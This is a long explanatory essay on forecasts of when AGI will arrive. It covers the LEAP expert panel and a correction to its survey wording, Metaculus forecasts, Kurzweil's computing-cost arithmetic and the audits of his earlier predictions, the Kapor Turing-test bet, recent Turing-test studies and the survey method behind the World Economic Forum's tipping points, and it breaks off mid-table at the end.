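The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. Its first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presents LEAP as a way to map the full range of views among experts and the public. In the first three survey waves, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry experts worked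 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute calls the survey monthly, though it took about eleven months to reach the eighth wave.

The experts answer alongside 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in previous research. The institute weights this group's answers to match the national population, which can correct for differences in age or education but probably not for greater curiosity.

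Because the groups answer the same questions, wording can't easily explain the differences between their forecasts. In the first three waves, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts the institute compared. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public said 12 percent.

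The different groups of experts differed much less from one another. The institute compared each pair of groups on each suitable question. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed statistically significant differences, while chance alone would produce about 20. The forecasts did not clearly support economists' reputation for doubting AI or industry staff's reputation for overselling it.

Individual experts disagree a great deal. The top quarter forecast that drugs discovered by AI would make up at least 50 percent of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter forecast 10 percent or less. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed with one another, they would still give wide ranges.

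### An even chance by 2050, on one condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. For this wave, AGI meant an AI system, sold commercially, that outperformed a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

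The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert said 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

These median years are conditional on the panel reaching agreement before 2100, so they leave out the 20 percent chance that it does not. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

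| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This is an approximation because it treats the medians as though one expert had given all of them. The gap between the conditional and unconditional medians grows quickly as the chance of AGI before 2100 falls. A forecaster who put that chance at only 50 percent could still name 2050 as the conditional median, but the overall chance would not reach 50 percent until 2100.

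AI Impacts' 2047 date for HLMI is unconditional, so it should be compared with LEAP's unconditional date of 2057, not its conditional date of 2050. LEAP's experts in 2026 therefore expected AGI ten years later than AI researchers in 2023 expected HLMI, even though HLMI covers physical work and LEAP's AGI does not. Some of the gap may exist because LEAP's question also requires that the system be sold at a reasonable price and that most of the panel be convinced it counts as AGI. Differences between the two groups may account for the rest.

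The institute's own summary also states the definition imprecisely. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile, and the footnote leaves out the limit on cost.

### How much AI will matter by 2040

Wave 8 also repeated a question asked nine months earlier in the first wave. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, a "technology of the century". Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

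On average, experts in Wave 8 gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be at level 8 in 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. Levels 9 and 10 together correspond closely to transformative AI, so the experts' combined 35 percent for those levels is the closest thing in LEAP to a direct forecast of it. The same experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20 percent. The two forecasts are compatible because transformative AI could come before AGI. The comparison is rough because the impact figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians.

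To track changes of mind, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded to both the first wave and Wave 8. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The shift was clearer in the level respondents considered most likely. The share of these experts who chose level 8 rose from 38 percent to 53 percent. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7, with 38 percent, to level 8, with 43 percent.

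Because a panel follows the same people over time, it can show, as separate samples could not, that little of this was a general shift. After nine months, 74 percent of participants were within one level of their first forecast. Another 15 percent had become more impressed by AI and risen by more than a level, while 11 percent had become less impressed and fallen by more than a level, although they could all follow the same news. About a third of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters from the early waves are missing from the comparison, and nobody knows how their forecasts would have changed.

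The rest of Wave 8 covered nearer-term developments, including how long a software task AI could complete, and AI's effects on people and society. In the survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public. Most experts, 72.7 percent, thought AI would make people better at solving problems. A smaller majority, 58.3 percent, thought it would help people with difficult decisions, while only 36.9 percent of the public agreed. About two-thirds of experts and a similar share of the public expected people to get worse at forming personal relationships, while superforecasters were split almost evenly.

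### What "23 percent" meant

After publication, the institute had to describe the results of one question from the first wave again. For that question, panelists read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can book a good family holiday. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and finds new cures for cancer without help. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

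The institute then asked panelists what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. When it published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. But these figures are predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

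Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, added it to an earlier complaint about the scenarios themselves. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through how far apart the two numbers could be. A simplified version of that calculation starts with a panelist who believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. This panelist expects 90 percent of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent to vote that way, mistakenly, if it is not. The expected share of votes is then

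0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scores this question by squared error, so 36 percent is the panelist's best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent, the share expected in the likelier case. A panelist who has the same view of the panel but answers 23 percent believes that rapid progress has a probability of only about 4 percent. A panelist's answer equals their own probability of rapid progress only if they trust the whole panel to vote correctly.

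Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. Some of the answers are therefore probably plain probabilities and others are predicted vote shares, and there is no way to tell which are which.

The institute corrected the text by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the forecasts can be scored. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about colleagues separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from the panel's view. titotal replied that one number can't do this, because a panelist who answers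 50 percent may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking for each person's own probability first and adding a question that can be scored. The error affects one of 18 questions, and titotal accepted Karger's point that the report's main findings also had other support.

The correction did not address Bouchard's earlier complaint that even the slow scenario describes a great deal of progress. People might treat it as the minimum because it is the lowest option offered. One of the report's authors answered that "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The disagreement depends partly on which part of the scenario is considered. The line about freelance programming no longer looks extreme, since Forecasting Research Institute figures from May 2026 include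 a model that succeeded at software tasks of about three hours 80 percent of the time. Household robots are further behind. Bouchard cited a forecast on the website Metaculus that put a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Only an experiment that gave some panelists a slower option could measure how much the lowest option affects their answers. The institute has said that it is running tests of wording within LEAP.

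In Wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that a majority of the panel would agree, so its AGI forecast avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. But the answers still combine beliefs about AGI with beliefs about the panel. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2045 might name a later year because they expect colleagues to take time to admit it.

The institute's summary of another wave has also drawn criticism. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting, and argues that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report also applies to the 23 percent figure.

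### Groups that expect AGI within ten years

In February 2026, attendees of a summit on risks to humanity's survival answered a survey about AGI, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Most were leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety. Their median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Nobody named a year later than 2045. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used it that way. These jobs include physical work such as building and cutting hair, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

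Specialists in another field gave similar dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, and they were 90 percent confident that it would arrive by 2040.

The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who signs up into a community forecast, and members can revise their predictions at any time. Its main AGI question asks when someone will announce a single system that meets four conditions. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, describes one condition as a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio in which judges try to tell the system from a person. The system must also have robotic skills.

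The Metaculus community's median has moved in both directions. In 2020 it was about 50 years away. By February 2025, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, but in late October 2025 the forecast shown beside a related question by Anthony (2020) was June 2033. It was still 2033 in February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In late July 2026, Metaculus put the date at November 8, 2030, and at September 3, 2027 for an easier version of the question.

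An exact day gives a false impression of precision. In February 2025, the middle half of the community's probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038, so the later swings of about three years were small compared with the uncertainty members were already reporting. The community's membership also changes. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by that October, so a change in the headline date could come from old members changing their minds or from new ones bringing different views.

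### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Individual forecasters can explain what would change their minds, information that a group median doesn't contain. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

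Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But Patel argues that AI companies need new theory less than mathematicians do. The companies want training methods that work, and they can test thousands of candidates and measure the results.

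Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addressed a reply from Cindy Wu, who had written that choosing the right measure is most of the work. A system can learn to score well on a poor measure without becoming more capable. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Patel also said that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends on automated research making as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. Patel cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a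 year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the acceleration will go so far so soon. In a discussion on November 27, published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median year for full automation. The participants mainly disagreed about what happens if AI systems improve AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. If better methods alone can keep the process going, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, put it above 50 percent.

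### Why the dates differ

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work, and most panelists agree | about 2057, or 2050 if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | the same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Erdil | full automation | 2040 |
| AI safety leaders | AI could do over 90 percent of jobs, physical ones included | 2033 |
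| Metaculus | one system passes four tests, including robotics | November 2030 |

Different definitions may explain a good part of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could meet all four Metaculus conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the conditions tests long independent projects. Conversely, a system that already did most office work could still fail the robotics condition.

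The safety leaders' definition is harder to meet than LEAP's in one way, since it includes physical jobs, and easier in others, since it allows for some jobs that AI can't do and does not require AI to beat the top tenth of professionals. Those differences probably don't explain all of the 24 years between 2033 and 2057. Selection is a more likely explanation, because people who think AGI is a century away seldom work on preventing disasters from it and are unlikely to attend a summit on the subject.

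Forecasts from two groups of skilled forecasters, both using the Metaculus definition of AGI, give a sense of how much selection can affect the results. The 33 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2048 (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts their even chance at 2060). A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave it about a 28 percent chance by 2030. Selection can't explain the whole gap of about 18 years, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Samotsvety's own forecast had moved considerably earlier since 2022, which suggests that news about AI accounted for a fair share of the gap.

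Some disagreement remains even when people are discussing the same event. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different timelines. For example, Erdil put the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Patel reports that both men thought this gap was not huge. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

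## Ray Kurzweil's dates and their record

Ray Kurzweil has not changed his AGI date, whereas the Metaculus community has moved its own by decades since 2020. Kurzweil, an inventor who built the first scanner able to read print in any typeface and has since worked at Google, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that AI would reach human level by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the Singularity for 2045, when people would have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence beyond what we can now imagine. He still held to his dates in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu, 2026).

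Kurzweil bases both dates on the falling cost of computing, so readers can repeat the arithmetic and see which numbers matter. They can't do that with a survey respondent's guess.

### A trend made of S-curves

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil explains that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calls this trend the law of accelerating returns.

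Progress in any single technology is slow while engineers are learning, then fast, then slow again as they approach physical limits, tracing a stretched S. Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over whenever an old one stalls. Computing has moved from electromechanical machines to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and his chart of computing power per dollar since 1939 is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors onto a chip, covers only the most recent part of that line.

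Suppose each technology makes computing 1,000 times cheaper over 15 years and then stalls. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so if a successor is always ready, computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. If each successor arrives five years late, it doubles every two years. The long record is good evidence that successors have arrived in the past, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will be on time.

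Kurzweil also writes about the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and seems to explode. In the 2024 book, he places the start of the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. Where an exponential appears to bend depends on the chart's axes, so the knee is a tipping point only in the loose sense. It would be a real feature of the trend if the doubling time were getting shorter, and Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on that happening.

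### The calculation behind 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book. It measures computing power in calculations per second (cps).

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys in the early 2030s | 10¹⁷ cps | extrapolated trend |
| World spending on computing by 2030 | $10¹² a year | extrapolated from more than $10¹¹ in 2005 |
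| New computing power a year, early 2030s | 10²⁶ cps | the two figures above |
| All living human brains | 10²⁶ cps | Kurzweil's estimate |
| What $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ cps | extrapolated trend |
| New computing power a year, mid-2040s | 10³⁵ cps | the same spending at the new price |
| Ratio to all human brains | 10⁹ | Kurzweil's threshold for the Singularity |

A trillion dollars a year would buy a billion computers at $1,000 each. If each ran at 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps), together they would add 10²⁶ cps of capacity a year. Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains is also 10²⁶ cps, or about 10¹⁶ cps per brain if the population is rounded up to ten billion. The computer industry would therefore add the equivalent of all human brains every year in the early 2030s.

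Kurzweil dates the Singularity to the mid-2040s, when he expects the intelligence added each year to be a billion times as large as all human brainpower. The earlier events, in his view, would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

### Which numbers move the date

The price of computing is the best-measured part of Kurzweil's argument. In his 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the rate he gives.

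The 2005 calculation requires a much faster rate. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps takes about 30 doublings. To fit them all between 2032 and 2045, computing power per dollar has to double about every five months. At one doubling every 16 months, the 30 doublings take 40 years, which moves the date to roughly 2072. Kurzweil expected the growth rate to rise, but the nearly straight line in his newer chart shows little sign of that acceleration.

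The brain estimate is far less certain than the price trend, yet an error in it matters less than one might think. The shift in the date is

shift = log₂(error) × doubling time

If a brain needs 100 times as much computation as Kurzweil assumed, the industry needs another 6.6 doublings. With the five-month doubling time implied by the book, this moves the Singularity from 2045 to about 2048. With the measured doubling time of 16 months, the delay is about nine years. If the brain needs 100 times less computation, the date moves earlier by the same amount. The strength of arguments from exponential growth is that even a large error in the target shifts the date by only a few years, as long as the growth continues.

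The billion-fold threshold matters more, and Kurzweil chose it rather than measured it. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be profound and disruptive. If the threshold were a thousand times human brainpower and everything else in the book stayed the same, the Singularity would come in about 2036. Choosing a different multiple can therefore move the date by a decade or so.

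AI Impacts also found smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares all living brains with the computers built in one year, when he should count every computer in use, though the two totals would be similar if hardware lasts only a few years. He also argues that machines will think better than people because they are accurate and can always run at full capacity, but these advantages don't show that a given machine is better overall.

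### Why 2029 needs a separate argument

Human-level AI requires far less hardware than the Singularity because it has to match only one brain. It also requires software. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that computing capacity was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected scientists to find the software by reverse-engineering the brain.

His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He concluded that the software and hardware would both be ready by the end of the 2020s. But these trends measure how much data researchers have about the brain, and are weak evidence of how much they still need to understand. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware in years, so he has not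 shown that the two will be ready together. Critics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

AI companies then took a different route, training language models on enormous quantities of text rather than copying the brain in detail. Kurzweil now describes deep learning, the method behind these models, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. That is a much looser connection to the brain than the reverse-engineering he had predicted. But cheap computing made the new models possible, so his argument about hardware has held up better than his argument about software.

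### The same dates in 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 and his law of accelerating returns. By the time he wrote it, other forecasters had moved closer to his 2029 date. He notes that the Metaculus consensus matched it in May 2022 and later went as early as 2026, which he says put him "technically in the *slow*-timelines camp".

But his account of what happens in 2045 has changed. The 2005 calculation compares a year's output of computers with all human brains. In the opening chapters of the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He predicts that the artificial parts of their minds will at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, and that by 2045 people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

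Going from thousands to millions takes about ten doublings, or 13 years at one doubling every 16 months. At the growth rate Kurzweil has measured, this version of the Singularity can therefore fit between the early 2030s and 2045, unlike the billion-fold version. But it requires a safe, high-capacity connection between the brain and the cloud within about a decade, and the price of computing does not indicate when surgeons and engineers will achieve that.

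In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin revisits his original review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. He identifies Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's case and compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away. The comparison does not quite fit Kurzweil, who has changed the content of his prediction since 2005 but kept its date of 2045.

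### What volunteers made of the 1999 predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions about daily life in 2009 and 2019. They are old enough to check, and they come from the same way of thinking as Kurzweil's two famous dates.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated statements as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, and one of these volunteers rated all 172. Giving each volunteer equal weight, instead of each rating, made very little difference to the result, so the volunteers who rated the most statements had not skewed it. Another group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the predictions more harshly.

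In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. They found 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecidable, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

| Predictions for | Judges | True or weakly true | Undecidable | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
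| 2009 | Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and he did particularly badly on virtual reality. He also expected computers to use three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers still used silicon. He did better on software. One reader of the audit pointed out in 2020 that live captions, speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary use only in the previous few years, and that few people in 1999 would have predicted them from the methods of the time.

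Armstrong had told the volunteers to ignore the Covid-19 pandemic, so the school closures of 2020 did not count in favor of Kurzweil's predictions of remote teaching. This was sensible, because Kurzweil had expected remote teaching to be normal and the closures were an emergency. A prediction that came true a few years late could count as false, so Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039 to see how many predictions had just been too early.

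These percentages are hard to compare with chance. Tossing a coin would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, but someone who invents detailed statements about the world ten years ahead should get most of them wrong. Armstrong therefore considered even a 30 percent success rate much better than chance. The audits do not show whether Kurzweil beat other well-informed people, because nobody had asked a comparison group to judge the same statements in 1999. Some statements were also easy, and the volunteers had to ignore difficulty, so a safe prediction counted as much as a bold one.

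### How Kurzweil scored 86 percent

Kurzweil's own scores for his 2009 predictions are about twice as high as the volunteers' 42 percent. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the journalist John Rennie reported that Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in total. In a later count, Kurzweil divided the predictions into 147 and accepted 127 of them, or 86 percent. That count also covers the predictions for 2009, not those for 2019, which had much worse results that came later.

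Lateness explains part of the difference. Kurzweil rated 12 of the 127 only "essentially correct", meaning that they had come true a little late or soon would. Without them, his score is still 78 percent.

Vague wording made Kurzweil's predictions easier to defend. He predicted eyeglasses with displays that project images into the wearer's eyes. When a critic objected, he replied that such devices existed and that he had never said they would be common. He did predict that three-dimensional chips would be common, and defended this by saying that many chips used vertical stacking. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest by 2015.

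Many of the predictions also combine several claims. Kurzweil wrote that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers, much lighter and thinner than before, that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and that people would typically carry at least a dozen of them, linked in a network around the body. A judge could mark the whole passage true because of the portable computers or false because of the jewellery, depending on how strict they are. Splitting a prediction into separate claims can instead count a qualification as a success. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 there would be intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. An assessor marked the first claim false and the second true, giving him one success out of two, although the second merely limits the first.

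The choice of judge probably matters most. If every statement that the nine volunteers found undecidable had been counted as correct, Kurzweil's score would have risen only from 42 to 54 percent. The remaining 32-point gap with his own score must come from differences in how people divided the predictions, read the words or understood the technology of 2009. Volunteers may have missed products that Kurzweil knew about, but he was grading his own work, with his reputation and several books at stake. The independent scores are a better guide to what an ordinary reader of his book should have expected.

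### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil agreed to much stricter terms for his best-known prediction. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

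*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. A computer that all three judges call human still fails if two of them rank it least human.

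A committee chooses the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third. A session has at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. The committee may have to set that number, and its choice could determine who wins.

Kurzweil has already passed up one chance to say that his Turing test prediction had come true. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the test that year, he found the chatbot inadequate and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

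### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

The evidence is much stronger now. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. The figure was only 36 percent without those instructions, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Participants picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, which shows that they could recognise an unconvincing machine.

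The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three suitably prompted systems were picked as the human at least half the time. The researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations, still only an eighth of the time allowed by the bet.

A Finnish experiment came closer to the two hours, with games that had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the AI for the human and three were undecided.

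The judges often erred by treating slang and missing commas as signs of a person. When they judged by language, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they looked for the known strengths and weaknesses of AI models, a technique a well-prepared judge in the Kapor bet would surely use.

The long games were less demanding than their length suggests, since participants typically asked only five questions of their own and had to answer another player's questions while they judged. The sample was also small, at 36 games. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that every judge is right, Segersven and Henttonen measured 0.03, but their data are compatible with anything from about −0.30 to 0.36. The model may have been indistinguishable from a Finn, or the judges may have been modestly better than chance at telling them apart, by a margin too small for 36 games to reveal.

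None of these experiments used the bet's rules, so none settles the bet, but they make a win for Kurzweil look likely. In October 2025, before the Finnish test, 525 forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass on the bet's terms before 2030. On a similar question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was May 2029, which implies only a little better than an even chance by the deadline. The difference may come from the exact conditions or from the smaller group of 175 people who answered the second question, but in either case a lot depends on how hard the judges try.

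A win would also prove less than Kurzweil expected, because an AI could pass the bet's test without being able to do most of the work that people do. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that an AI able to pass a valid test would be far beyond the best people in most fields, and would have to hide its abilities to seem human. But Bergen attributes GPT-4.5's success to making mistakes as a person would, and now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

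Kurzweil's date of 2029 is still early for AI that can do most of what people do, but no longer eccentric. By July 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI was less than a year after his deadline, but the LEAP experts' median was still decades later.

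## The World Economic Forum's tipping points in Klaus Schwab's book

Klaus Schwab took his dates from a survey, whereas Kurzweil calculated his from the price of computing. Schwab founded the World Economic Forum, which brings business and political leaders to Davos, Switzerland, every January. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), he argues that digital, physical and biological technologies are merging, and that this will change society faster and more deeply than earlier industrial revolutions did. He wrote the book in less than three months to have it ready for a Davos meeting on the same theme, and the Forum announced its release on 15 January in *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016).

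The book's section "Tipping Points" presents 21 events, and an appendix of nearly fifty pages describes them one by one. The events come from the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), which reports on a survey that one of the Forum's expert councils launched in March 2015. The council received 816 responses from executives and experts in information and communications technology.

### Market shares and first instances

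The report defines tipping points as "moments when specific technological shifts hit mainstream society", which is the loose sense of the phrase. Twelve of the 21 events are shares, such as 90 percent of the population using smartphones. Eight are first instances, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver, and one is a total, a trillion sensors connected to the internet. In the strict sense, a tipping point also needs a reason for the change to sustain itself beyond the stated figure, and the report gives none for any of the 21.

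The entry on driverless cars comes closest to describing a strict tipping point. The report lists higher insurance costs for people who still drive themselves as a possible effect. This could create a tipping point, because each person who switched would raise the cost for the remaining drivers and push more of them to switch. But the report treats the higher cost as a side effect and does not claim that this process would start when driverless cars reached 10 percent of all cars.

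The first instances do not fit even the report's own definition of a tipping point. One transplant of a printed liver would be a medical milestone, but it would not make printed livers mainstream.

### How the survey produced a year

For each event, respondents chose a date range, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never". The council excluded everyone who answered "never" and averaged the other answers, counting each range as a number of years and weighting it by the number of people who chose it. The resulting dates run from 2018, for free and unlimited data storage, to 2027, for storing 10 percent of the world's economic output on a blockchain, the kind of shared digital ledger that Bitcoin uses.

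Suppose ten people had answered a question in 2015 about when a tipping point would occur, with six saying in ten years and four saying never. The council would have dropped the four, averaged the six and published 2025 as the date. It would also have published 2025 if nine had said never and one had said in ten years.

The council said in an appendix that it had considered counting "never" as an arbitrary number, such as 50, but thought this less sound. In the example, counting "never" as 50 years would give a mean of 26 years, or 2041, and most of that would come from the arbitrary 50. Calculating a median doesn't require such a number, because "never" only has to count as later than every date. The median in the example is still ten years, but two more answers of "never" would have made the median "never" as well.

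The share of respondents who answered "never" ranged from 1 percent for driverless cars to 30.5 percent for an AI on a company's board. The last column of this table shows how the published dates of the four AI events change if each "never" counts as 50 years.

| Event | Answered "never" | Published mean | Mean with "never" as 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
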